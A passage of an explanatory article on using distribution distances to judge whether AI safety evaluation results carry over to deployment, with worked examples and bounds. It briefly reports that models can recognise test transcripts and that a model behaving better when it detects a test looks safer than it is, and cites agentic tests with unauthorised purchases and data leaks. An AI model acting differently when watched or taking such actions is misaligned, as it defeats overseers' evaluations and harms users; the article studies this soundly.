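# Using distribution distance to predict whether AI safety evaluation results hold in deployment

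## What it means for an evaluation result to carry over to deployment

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, test each new model for harmful behaviour before releasing it. In a safety evaluation, the developer usually runs the model on a set of prompts, and human raters or another model with written instructions sort the responses into harmful and acceptable. The share of harmful responses is the model's harm rate. This rate describes the model's behaviour on those prompts, but the developer wants to know how often the model will do harm among its users, who will type things that weren't in the test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than a hundred experts, found that evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the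 OECD's AI site.

A model's failure rate on an evaluation can be far from its failure rate in deployment. For sexual content, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model, states that the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced disallowed output 5.2% of the time on a set of difficult prompts. OpenAI forecast a rate of 0.07% for ordinary ChatGPT traffic, about seventy times lower. The forecast is an estimate made by replaying past user conversations on the new model, not a count of failures after release. From the previous model, GPT-5.5, to Sol, the failure rate fell slightly on the difficult prompts, from 5.6% to 5.2%, but rose in the forecast, from 0.05% to 0.07%. The fall may well be noise, and the rise passed only a lenient significance test. Still, the results on the difficult prompts alone would have given no reason to expect a rise.

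One idea is to measure how much the test prompts differ from users' prompts, and to use that distance to decide how far to trust the test. Statistics offers many such distances. The Wasserstein distance, for example, is the smallest average distance one must move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. Whether any of these distances helps depends on what we need it to do, which takes some notation to state precisely.

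### Harm rates and the transfer gap

Let Q be the distribution of test inputs (the evaluation distribution) and P the distribution of inputs that the released system receives (the deployment distribution). For an input x, the harm function h(x) is the probability that a fixed scoring rule judges the model's response harmful. It is a probability because models sample their answers, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses an example from Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 adversarial prompts, and for one of the four prompts it flagged, the attack worked in only about half of the samples.

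The harm rate in the evaluation is the average of h over Q, and the harm rate in deployment is its average over P. The transfer gap is the difference:

$$\text{transfer gap} = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x) - \sum_x Q(x)\,h(x)$$

A positive gap means the evaluation understated the harm. For rare harms, the ratio of the two rates is often more useful than the difference, because a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point can be a negligible change or a tenfold increase.

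The definitions do not link the average under Q to the average under P. Suppose a model gives no harmful response to 2,100 test prompts. By Kaur's calculation, the harm rate under Q is then below 0.14%, with 95% confidence. But if the model fails only on inputs that make up a tiny share of Q and nearly all of P, it can pass the test and still have a harm rate near 100% in deployment. Testing more prompts from Q does not fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the rate under Q more precise. Kaur concludes that a clean result puts no upper limit on harm in deployment without a further assumption linking P to Q. She compares this to drug trials, where a substitute measure such as a laboratory reading supports claims about patients' health only if it predicts health in the population that will take the drug.

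### A small example

Suppose there are only three types of prompt. An embedding model, which assigns each text a vector so that we can compute distances between texts, places the three types at 0, 1 and 3 on a single axis.

| Position | Share of test prompts (Q) | Share of user prompts (P) | Harm rate | Harm rate after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
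| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4% | 0.1% |
| **Evaluation result** | | | 0.57% | 2.91% |
| **Deployment rate** | | | 1.39% | 1.78% |
| **Transfer gap** | | | +0.82 points | −1.13 points |

With the original harm rates, the overall harm rate in the evaluation is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.57%. Weighting the same rates by the users' shares gives 1.39%, about 2.4 times as much. The result is higher because the model misbehaves most on prompts at position 3, which are three times as common among users' prompts as in the test.

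If we swap the harm rates at positions 0 and 3, the prompts keep their positions and both sets of shares stay the same, so any distance between Q and P is unchanged. But the harm rate is now 2.91% in the evaluation and 1.78% in deployment, so the evaluation goes from understating the deployment harm rate to overstating it.

A laboratory that knew the three harm rates and the users' mix could reweight its test results and get 1.39% directly, without using a distance. But real prompts hardly ever repeat, and some of what users send has no counterpart in the test, so there is no measured harm rate to reweight. The laboratory then has to assume that the model behaves on an unfamiliar prompt roughly as it does on nearby ones, and it needs a distance to measure how near they are.

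### Changes in the inputs and changes in behaviour

The example changes only the mix of inputs, while behaviour on any given input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Under concept shift, the behaviour or the right label changes for the same recorded input. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses "X shift" for a change in the inputs and "Y|X shift" for a change in the label given the input. In a safety evaluation, the label is the verdict of harmful or acceptable.

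Figures in Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, yield a language-model example of covariate shift. They list how often Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused four kinds of harmful request, from 97.8% for self-harm down to 80.6% for violence and extremism. Beside these they set the frequency of each kind in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, where sexual content made up 5.93% of queries and self-harm 0.05%. A test with equal numbers of prompts of each kind would find the model failing to refuse 10.4% of the time. Weight the four kinds as WildChat's users did, and the figure is 15.4%, although the model refuses each kind exactly as often as before. (The sum takes for granted that the test's prompts within each kind resemble the users' own, and they may not.)

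The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) provides an example of concept shift. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks in email, browsing and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes likely. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases. OpenAI then added the confirmation policy that users get by default, which contains instructions on when the model must stop and ask for approval. The rate on the same tasks fell to 8.0%, less than half the original, even though the distance between the two sets of tasks is zero by any measure. The newer GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so one could not apply a standard discount for the policy either.

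Something similar happens in chat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 records that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt, the text Anthropic places before every conversation there, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Anthropic had also updated that prompt to address most of a regression in how the earlier Mythos 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. The correct label for a response can change as well. OpenAI sets stricter limits on sexual content and gore when it believes a user is under 18, so the same answer to the same prompt can be acceptable for one user but not for another.

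Whether these count as concept shift depends on what the evaluator records as the input. If x is only the user's message, a new system prompt changes h, but if x includes the system prompt, the new prompt changes the input, and a distance computed on the full text could reflect that change. An evaluator who measures distances only between user messages in effect ignores everything that surrounds them.

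Both kinds of shift usually arrive together. Write h′ for the harm function in deployment and h for the one in the test, and the gap splits in two:

$$\text{transfer gap} = \sum_x \big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)\,h(x) + \sum_x P(x)\,\big(h'(x)-h(x)\big)$$

The left-hand sum is the effect of the new mix of inputs, and the right-hand sum is the effect of changed behaviour. In the original version of the example, suppose the released system carries an instruction that halves the harm rate at every position. The new mix still adds 0.82 percentage points and the instruction removes 0.695, leaving a gap of 0.125. A laboratory that saw only the final figures, 0.57% in the test and 0.695% among users, might wrongly conclude that its test prompts were representative.

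Separating the two effects in real data is harder. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), an experimental study of methods for estimating how common a class is, excludes cases of concept shift in which the inputs also change, on the ground that a method would then have nothing fixed to learn from. Chen and Xia point out that when deployment contains inputs that are absent from the test, behaviour under test conditions is undefined for those inputs, so the usual measure of concept shift can take any value. Their definition avoids this by comparing neighbouring inputs instead of identical ones.

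### Why safety tests differ from use

Some of the mismatch between evaluation and deployment is deliberate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, gives three reasons why the usual evaluations are poor guides to how often a model misbehaves in deployment. These reasons do not all shift the gap between misbehaviour rates in evaluation and deployment in the same direction.

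Test suites cover a narrow range of risks and interactions. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% covered only risks that their designers had defined in advance, and 68% used a single exchange between user and model. Such evaluations will miss failures that nobody anticipated or that arise only in long conversations, and those failures may then occur in deployment.

Developers also choose prompts for their difficulty. OpenAI builds its hard-prompt sets around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns in the Astra card that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". This resembles the swapped version of the example, where the test prompts are concentrated in the region where the model fails and most user prompts fall outside it. Such a test is useful for finding weaknesses, but its harm rate will normally be higher than the rate in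 deployment.

Finally, tests are recognisable. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 full transcripts and asked it to judge which were tests. It flagged at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of traditional evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer in the evaluation than it is in deployment.

### Three jobs for a distance

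A distance between Q and P could be used to bound the transfer gap, to rank tests by how well their results will transfer, or to predict the size of the gap. If a distance works for one of these purposes, that is weak evidence that it works for the others.

A bound is a guarantee that the deployment rate will not exceed the evaluation rate by more than some multiple of the distance. A developer could use it in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Chen and Xia note that most theory on distribution shift is meant to produce results of this form. Their own result assumes a Lipschitz condition, which here would cap how fast h can change per unit of distance. Supporting a bound therefore requires a proof and grounds for believing that the cap holds for the model in question. Experiments in which distance and harm happened to rise together provide neither.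 If the model refuses one prompt and answers a nearly identical one, the cap can be forced so high that the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but consistent with any harm rate up to 100%.

Ranking test suites is a less demanding use of distance. A laboratory with five suites may only want to know which one to trust most, and for that the units of distance don't matter and no theorem is needed. It needs a track record that covers a fair number of suites, gives each suite's distance from P and the gap that appeared later, and shows whether closer suites had smaller gaps. Even a good record covers only comparisons between suites. The two columns of harm rates in the example could be two categories of harm scored on the same prompts. Both categories would then have the same distance, so distance could not rank them, even though their gaps differ in size and sign.

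A forecast has to give the size and sign of the gap between the evaluation and deployment rates. Testing a forecasting method requires committing to predictions before release, measuring the deployment rate afterwards with the same scoring rule, and repeating this over enough releases to learn how large the errors usually are. Williams and colleagues, who forecast by replaying conversations rather than by distance, use two scores. Directional accuracy measures whether they correctly predicted that a misbehaviour would become more or less common, and rate calibration measures how close the predicted rate came to the actual one. They treat calibration as the more ambitious standard. Distance alone cannot predict the gap, because in the example the same distance goes with gaps of +0.82 points and −1.13 points. A forecast also requires knowing where the model fails and whether those cases are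 more common in deployment than in the test.

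## How the distance between two datasets is computed

To compute any of these distances, an evaluator needs a sample of test prompts from Q and a sample of user prompts from P. Most methods first turn each prompt into a vector, called an embedding. *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, 2020), for example, embeds sentences with the language model BERT. The methods differ in how they compare the two sets of vectors. Sampling error and the choice of embedding affect all of them, but we set those problems aside for now. The example with three types of prompt is small enough to work through by hand. The types sit at positions 0, 1 and 3, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the test and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 among users.

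The simplest measure, total variation distance, ignores the positions and takes half the sum of the differences in share, here (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. This is the fraction of the test that would have to be replaced to match the users' mix. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses a version twice as large, which would be 0.6. Total variation is nearly useless when applied directly to real prompts, because two samples of prompts rarely have any in common. The distance would come out close to its maximum of 1 even if both samples came from the same users. The other measures avoid this problem by using positions, grouping prompts, or limiting which differences count.

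### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance requires a ground cost, which is the price of moving one unit of probability from one point to another. The usual choice is the distance between the two embeddings. A transport plan π then states how much probability goes from each test point to each user point. What leaves each test point must add up to its share under Q, and what arrives at each user point must add up to its share under P. Many plans satisfy this, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest:

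$$W_1(Q,P)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{x,x'}\pi(x,x')\,|x-x'|$$

In the example, the test has 0.3 too much at position 0. One optimal plan moves that 0.3 to position 1 and moves the 0.2 already at position 1 to position 3. Multiplying each amount by the distance it moves and adding the results gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7.

Now suppose the third type of prompt sits at position 10 instead of 3. The same plan gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.1, three times as large. The total variation distance is still 0.3, because it depends only on how many prompts differ, not on how far apart they are. The transfer gap is also unchanged, because the shares and harm rates are the same. The Wasserstein distance's extra sensitivity to how far apart prompts are is therefore useful only if distance in the embedding is related to how the model behaves.

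The distance also depends on the ground cost. Another plan moves 0.1 from position 0 to 1 and 0.2 from 0 to 3, which also costs 0.7. If the cost is the squared distance, however, this plan costs 1.9 and the first one 1.1, because squaring penalizes a few long moves more than many short ones. The square root of the lower figure, about 1.05, is the 2-Wasserstein distance.

With n prompts in each sample, the plan is a table with n² entries, and finding the best plan means solving a linear program. The time this takes grows roughly as n³ log n, so doubling the number of prompts in each sample makes the calculation more than eight times as long.

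### Two faster approximations

In *Sinkhorn Distances*, Cuturi (2013) made the problem easier to solve by adding an entropy term that favours spread-out plans. The evaluator computes the matrix C of costs between every test prompt and every user prompt, and replaces each entry with exp(−C/ε), where ε sets the amount of smoothing. They then rescale the rows to add up to the test shares, rescale the columns to add up to the user shares, and repeat both steps until both sets of totals match. Cuturi found this method, called the Sinkhorn algorithm, several orders of magnitude faster than the usual solvers. In *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration*, Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet (2017) proved that it can approximate the true cost in time nearly linear in the size of the n × n cost matrix, which is roughly quadratic in the number of prompts.

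Smoothing also biases the result. With very large ε, the plan pairs test and user prompts at random. In the example, this gives 1.22 instead of 0.7, and comparing the test with itself gives 0.78 instead of zero. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting half the result of comparing each dataset with itself. Two identical datasets then get zero, but the divergence between different datasets still depends on ε, so two Sinkhorn divergences are comparable only if they use the same ε. With very large ε, the example's divergence is only 1.22 − 0.39 − 0.66 = 0.17.

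The other approximation, the sliced Wasserstein distance, reduces the problem to one dimension, where transport only requires sorting both samples and matching them in order. *Differentiable Generalized Sliced Wasserstein Plans* (2025) explains that this takes n log n steps. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the method projects them onto a random direction, which gives one number per prompt. It then computes the distance between the two sets of numbers, repeats this for many random directions, and averages the results. Nguyen (2025) reviews the many variants in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*.

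Sliced distances are usually much smaller than unsliced ones because most random directions are nearly at right angles to the shift between two datasets. In 768 dimensions, a common embedding size, a shift of one unit shrinks to about 0.036 on a typical projection. An evaluator therefore shouldn't compare a sliced distance with an unsliced one.

### Adding labels: OTDD

None of these calculations uses labels. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi wanted to compare labelled datasets, including ones with unrelated labels, such as images of cars and images of dogs. Their optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD) treats each label as the distribution of the inputs that carry it. Write α_y for the inputs with label y. The cost of moving one labelled example to another is then

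$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\Big(d(x,x')^p+W_p^p(\alpha_y,\alpha_{y'})\Big)^{1/p}$$

The first term compares the inputs, and the second is a Wasserstein distance between the groups of inputs that have each label. The exponent p is usually 1 or 2. The method computes and stores the distance between every pair of labels, then solves an ordinary transport problem with the combined cost.

Computing the label distances takes the most time. If some labels cover a large share of the data, computing these distances exactly can take time of order n⁵ log n, which Alvarez-Melis and Fusi call prohibitive for all but toy datasets. They therefore approximate each label's inputs by a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, because the 2-Wasserstein distance between Gaussians has a formula. The resulting dataset distance is never larger than the exact OTDD, but it can be smaller.

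Before release, a laboratory could label the data with verdicts of harmful or acceptable on the previous model's logged answers, or with the category of each request, such as self-harm or violence, which a classifier can assign to both test and user prompts. Verdicts on the new model's answers would be the obvious label for a safety test, but nobody has them for real users before release. If the laboratory did have them for a fair sample, it could average them and wouldn't need a distance.

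Another option is to infer missing labels from the nearest labelled examples. *Generating Synthetic Datasets by Interpolating along Generalized Geodesics* (Fan and Alvarez-Melis, 2023) did this for image datasets with only a few labelled images. A laboratory could have raters judge a few hundred user conversations and use their verdicts to label the rest in the same way. However, this assumes that similar prompts get similar verdicts, which is what the laboratory needs to find out.

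Even with perfect verdicts, OTDD would be the same for both versions of the example, although their transfer gaps have opposite signs. With p = 1 and exact label distances, it is 1.4 in each version, with 0.7 from the positions and 0.7 from the labels. In both versions, user prompts lie further right than test prompts by the same average amount, and the label term measures that shift a second time.

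A more serious problem with using OTDD for safety is that it ignores the names of the labels. Suppose 90% of test prompts are at position 0 and always get acceptable answers, while 10% are at position 1 and always get harmful ones. In deployment the prompts are the same but every verdict is reversed. The harm rate rises from 10% to 90%, yet OTDD is zero, because the deployment label "harmful" covers exactly the prompts that the test label "acceptable" did. Ignoring names is reasonable when comparing cars with dogs, whose labels have no common meaning, but "harmful" means the same thing in the test and in deployment. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi note that prior knowledge about labels could supply a distance between them directly, so an evaluator could add a fixed amount to the distance between a harmful example and an acceptable one.

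### Sliced OTDD and its speed

*Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines OTDD with slicing. Slicing needs a single number for each data point, but OTDD treats each label as a whole distribution. The method therefore projects all of a label's inputs onto a random direction and computes a few moments of the result, such as the mean and the mean square, dividing each by a factorial to keep the higher moments from growing too large. It then uses random weights to add these moments to the projection of the data point itself. This turns every labelled example into one number, so the distance can be computed by sorting and averaging.

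The sliced version takes time of order L(n log n + dn) for L random projections, n examples per dataset and embeddings of dimension d, regardless of the number of labels. In tests on the MNIST and CIFAR10 image collections, the rival methods ran out of memory on datasets larger than about 30,000 images, while the sliced version handled the full collections. On text, it took roughly a tenth of the time of exact OTDD, even though it used 10,000 sentences per dataset and exact OTDD used 5,000.

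These savings depend on the number of projections. In an experiment with altered images, Nguyen and colleagues used 100,000 projections on datasets of 50,000 images each, which took nearly 15 hours. Exact OTDD took more than 20 hours on a tenth as many images. The older methods are probably adequate for comparing a test suite of a few thousand prompts with a user sample of similar size. Slicing is more attractive for large samples of user traffic, partly because most of the work can be done separately for each dataset. A laboratory could project and sort its user prompts once, then compare each new test suite with the stored result.

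### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces transport with average similarity. It uses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that scores how alike two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards zero as they move apart. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that the squared MMD is

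$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}_{P,P}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}\,k(x,y)$$

The squared MMD is the average similarity between two user prompts, plus the average similarity between two test prompts, minus twice the average similarity between a user prompt and a test prompt. If the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel. With σ = 1, the example gives 0.513 + 0.717 − 2 × 0.561 = 0.108, so the MMD is about 0.33.

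Moving the third type from position 3 to position 10 lowers the MMD slightly, to 0.32. Position 3 is already three kernel widths from position 0, so the kernel gives a similarity near zero at both distances. The width σ therefore determines which differences noticeably affect the MMD. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes a common rule of thumb of setting σ to the median distance between pairs of sample points.

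The type of kernel also matters. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, it is zero whenever they have the same mean and variance, even if their tails differ. Computing MMD takes time quadratic in the sample size, though Gretton and colleagues give a linear-time version that needs more data to be equally sensitive.

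MMD has a by-product called the witness function. For any prompt, its value is that prompt's average similarity to the user prompts minus its average similarity to the test prompts. An evaluator can sort user prompts by this value and read those with the highest values, which are the kinds of prompt the test most lacks.

### Proxy A-distance

If a classifier can easily tell test prompts from user prompts, the two distributions must differ. The proxy A-distance turns this into a number. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) sets out the procedure. Label every example from one dataset 1 and every example from the other 0, train a classifier on part of the combined data, and measure its error rate ε on the rest. Then

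$$\hat d_A = 2(1-2\varepsilon)$$

The distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than a coin flip, which is an error of 0.5, and 2 when the classifier is perfect.

In the example, the best rule is to guess "test" for position 0 and "user" for everything else. It is wrong for 40% of user prompts and 30% of test prompts, so with equal samples the error is 35% and the distance is 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.35) = 0.6. This is twice the total variation distance, and it does not change if the third type moves further away. *Domain Divergences* (Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020), a survey of such measures for text, leaves out the leading 2, so its values run from 0 to 1.

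The computed distance depends on the classifier. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* uses a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) uses either that or a deeper network. A linear classifier may miss a difference that a network detects. In theory one should use the best classifier of the chosen type, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that finding it is usually intractable. In practice people use an approximation, which tends to understate the distance.

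The distance also has a maximum of 2, which it reaches whenever the classifier separates the two samples perfectly, whether they differ slightly or greatly. Safety tests may well be close to this maximum, which would leave the proxy A-distance little room to rank one test suite above another. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge which transcripts were tests, its answers amounted to an error of at most 3.2% on samples of equal size, which gives a distance of at least 1.87.

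### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance summarises each cloud of embeddings by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and then compares the summaries:

$$FD=\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2\big(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

This is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances, and OTDD uses the same formula as its shortcut for labels. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it as the Fréchet Inception Distance, for judging image generators. In one dimension, it is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The means in the example are 0.5 and 1.2, and the standard deviations are about 0.92 and 1.25, so the distance is 0.49 + 0.11 = 0.60. The true squared 2-Wasserstein distance is 1.1, because the datasets also differ in ways that their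 means and standard deviations don't capture.

The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so it can miss differences that matter for rare harms. Suppose half of the test prompts are at −1 and half at +1, while 98% of user prompts are at 0, 1% are at about −7.07 and 1% are at about +7.07. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero, while the ordinary Wasserstein distance is about 1.1. If the model misbehaves only on the extreme 2% of user prompts, the test will not detect it because it contains none of those prompts, and the Fréchet distance will not show that they are missing.

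A large distance can also be hard to interpret. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) splits the distance into contributions from separate directions in the embedding. When images from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 were compared with a reference set of photographs, one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of the total. That direction mainly reflected whether a picture showed a single subject or a cluttered scene. Running the generator for more steps improved the images' score on a standard quality measure but increased the Fréchet distance, and two-thirds of the increase lay along that direction. Similarly, much of the distance between sets of prompt embeddings could be due to length or formatting. An evaluator could use the same split to check for this before treating the total as a sign of risk.

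### Word frequencies and MAUVE

Some measures don't need embeddings. In the setup of Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues, one removes very common words such as "the", keeps the 10,000 most frequent of the others, and counts how often each appears in the two datasets. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence then compares the two lists of frequencies:

$$KL(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If the three types in the example were three words, this measure would be 0.227 with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q would give 0.201. The measure becomes infinite if users type a word that never appears in the test. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing P and Q separately with their average, then averaging the two results. For the example, it is 0.052 out of a maximum of 0.693.

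Word counts take little compute, but they ignore word order. "My husband threatened my sister" and "my sister threatened my husband" have the same counts. Word counts also treat synonyms as unrelated, so a test written in formal English could look far from a set of user prompts that ask for the same things in slang.

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, apply KL divergence to embeddings instead. They designed the measure to compare machine-written text with human-written text, but one can put test prompts in place of the first and user prompts in place of the second. The method embeds all the texts, pools them, and sorts them into k clusters. Counting how many texts from each dataset fall into each cluster gives two histograms. For every mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1, one then plots a point with the coordinates

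$$\big(e^{-c\,KL(Q\|R)},\;e^{-c\,KL(P\|R)}\big)$$

where c is a scaling constant. The area under the resulting curve is the MAUVE score. It is a measure of closeness, not distance, so identical histograms score 1 and lower values mean a bigger difference.

The first coordinate falls when the test contains prompts that users would hardly ever send, and the second falls when users send prompts that the test lacks. The second mismatch is usually more worrying for a safety evaluation, so the whole curve is more informative than the area alone.

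Using too few clusters groups different prompts together, while using too many leaves each cluster nearly empty. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) recommends increasing the number of clusters with the cube root of the sample size, so a sample a thousand times larger gets only ten times as many clusters. With so few clusters, a rare and dangerous kind of request could easily end up in a large cluster of harmless ones, and a change in its frequency would then not affect the score.

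### Requirements, costs and blind spots

In the table, n is the number of prompts in each dataset, d the dimension of the embedding, L the number of random projections, and c the number of labels. The compute estimates exclude the embedding step. Only OTDD and its sliced version use labels, so the other measures cannot detect concept shift when the prompts stay the same.

| Measure | What it needs | Computing cost | Differences that leave it unchanged |
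|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, exact | Embeddings | n³ log n time, n² memory | Any change in labels or behaviour |
| Wasserstein, Sinkhorn | Embeddings, a smoothing level | About n² log n, more for higher accuracy | As for exact; heavy smoothing also shrinks real differences |
| Wasserstein, sliced | Embeddings | L(n log n + dn) | As for exact; too few projections can miss a shift in one direction |
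| OTDD with Gaussian labels | Embeddings, labels in both datasets | n³ log n + c²(d³ + nd²); less with Sinkhorn | Labels that swap names |
| Sliced OTDD | Embeddings, labels in both datasets | L(n log n + dn) | Labels that swap names |
| MMD | Embeddings, a kernel | n², or n for a less sensitive version | With a Gaussian kernel, almost any extra distance beyond a few kernel widths |
| Proxy A-distance | Embeddings or text, a classifier | Training the classifier | Differences the classifier cannot use; extra distance once it separates the samples |
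| Fréchet | Embeddings | nd² + d³ | Anything beyond mean and covariance, such as rare extremes |
| KL and Jensen–Shannon | Word counts | One pass through the text | Word order and context |
| MAUVE | Embeddings, clusters | Clustering the embeddings | Differences inside a cluster; how far apart the clusters are |

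## What the mathematical bounds guarantee

Most published bounds on the transfer gap come from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how a classifier trained on data from one source performs on data from another. That theory is mainly about choosing a classifier. An evaluator's problem is simpler because the model is already fixed, and we can derive the most useful bounds for this case in a few lines.

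The transfer gap is the sum of two effects. The input effect, the sum of (P(x) − Q(x))h(x), comes from the new mix of prompts. The behaviour effect comes from the change from h in the test to h′ in deployment, averaged over users' prompts. One can also split the gap by using h′ in the input effect and averaging the behaviour effect over test prompts. In the three-prompt example with instructions that halve every harm rate, this changes the input effect from +0.82 to +0.41 percentage points and the behaviour effect from −0.695 to −0.285, with the same total. How much harm the instructions prevented therefore depends on whether one averages over users' prompts or test prompts.

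### Limits on the input effect

If an evaluator knows only that h lies between 0 and 1, the bound has to cover the worst case, in which the model always does harm on prompts that are more common among users than in the test, and never on the others. The input effect then equals the sum of P − Q over those more common prompts, which is the total variation distance. In the example this distance is 0.3, so the bound is 30 percentage points, while the true gap is 0.82 percentage points.

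Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, give this bound using a distance defined to be twice as large. They call the bound uninformative in general, because the distance can be large even when a classifier transfers well. Between two samples of real prompts, the distance will be close to its maximum, so the bound will not rule out any error rate.

A much smaller limit is possible if h cannot change too quickly. Assume a Lipschitz condition, which means that for some constant L and any two prompts,

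$$|h(x)-h(x')|\le L\,|x-x'|$$

Now take any transport plan π that turns Q into P. Since π has the right totals at both ends, we can write the input effect as a sum over moves and apply the condition to each one:

$$\Big|\sum_{x,x'}\pi(x,x')\big(h(x')-h(x)\big)\Big|\le L\sum_{x,x'}\pi(x,x')\,|x-x'|$$

This holds for every plan, including the cheapest, so the input effect is at most L times the Wasserstein distance.

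In the example, the harm rate rises fastest between positions 1 and 3, from 0.5% to 4%, which is 1.75 percentage points per unit. The Wasserstein distance is 0.7, so the bound is 1.75 × 0.7 = 1.225 points. The bound exceeds the true gap of 0.82 points because it applies the steepest rate to every move. The optimal transport plan moves 0.3 of the probability from position 0 to position 1, where the harm rate rises by only 0.4 points per unit.

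Tightening this bound requires knowing more about h. The gap would be exactly +1.225 points if the harm rates were 0%, 1.75% and 5.25%, and exactly −1.225 points if they were 5.25%, 3.5% and 0%. Both harm functions have the same Lipschitz constant, so the bound doesn't determine whether the gap is positive or negative.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) gives a similar bound that replaces the Lipschitz constant with the norm of h in the kernel's function space. This norm measures how large and how uneven h is. The table compares the bounds for both versions of the example, using a Gaussian kernel of width 1 for the MMD.

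| What the evaluator knows about h | Distance | Limit on the gap, original | Limit on the gap, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lies between 0% and 100% | Total variation, 0.3 | 30 points | 30 points |
| It lies between 0.1% and 4% | Total variation, 0.3 | 1.17 points | 1.17 points |
| Its Lipschitz constant (1.75 or 3.5 points per unit) | Wasserstein, 0.7 | 1.225 points | 2.45 points |
| Its kernel norm (4.0 or 4.7 points) | MMD, 0.328 | 1.31 points | 1.54 points |
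| **True gap** | | **+0.82 points** | **−1.13 points** |

The rows share one pattern, which *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) calls an integral probability metric. The distance is the largest difference in average between P and Q that any function in a chosen set F can show. If h belongs to F, the input effect cannot exceed this distance, by definition. The distance is the Wasserstein distance when F is the set of functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the MMD when F is the set of functions with a kernel norm of at most 1. The difficulty is in showing that h belongs to F, possibly after rescaling.

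The example avoids this difficulty because we calculated L from the harm rates at all three positions, including those of users' prompts. A laboratory with that information could reweight its results and would not need a bound. Test results can establish only a minimum value for L. Suppose the test has 80% of its prompts at position 0, 20% at position 1 and none at position 3. The test harm rate is 0.18%, the steepest slope the laboratory can measure is 0.4 percentage points per unit, and the Wasserstein distance to users' prompts is 1.0. If the laboratory used that slope as L, it would wrongly conclude that the deployment rate is at most 0.58%, when it is 1.39%.

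### No distance limits the behaviour effect

If P and Q are identical, every distance between them is zero and so is the input effect. The model could still behave perfectly in the test and do harm on every prompt in deployment, giving a gap of 100 points. Bounding the behaviour effect therefore requires information about h′.

Ben-David and colleagues make this explicit in their simplest theorem. Domain-adaptation theorems concern a rule that predicts labels, but we can translate them. Let the label be the verdict on the model's response, and take the rule that predicts "acceptable" for every prompt. The rule is wrong exactly when the response is harmful, so its error rate is the harm rate. Writing R_Q and R_P for the harm rates in the evaluation and in deployment, the theorem becomes

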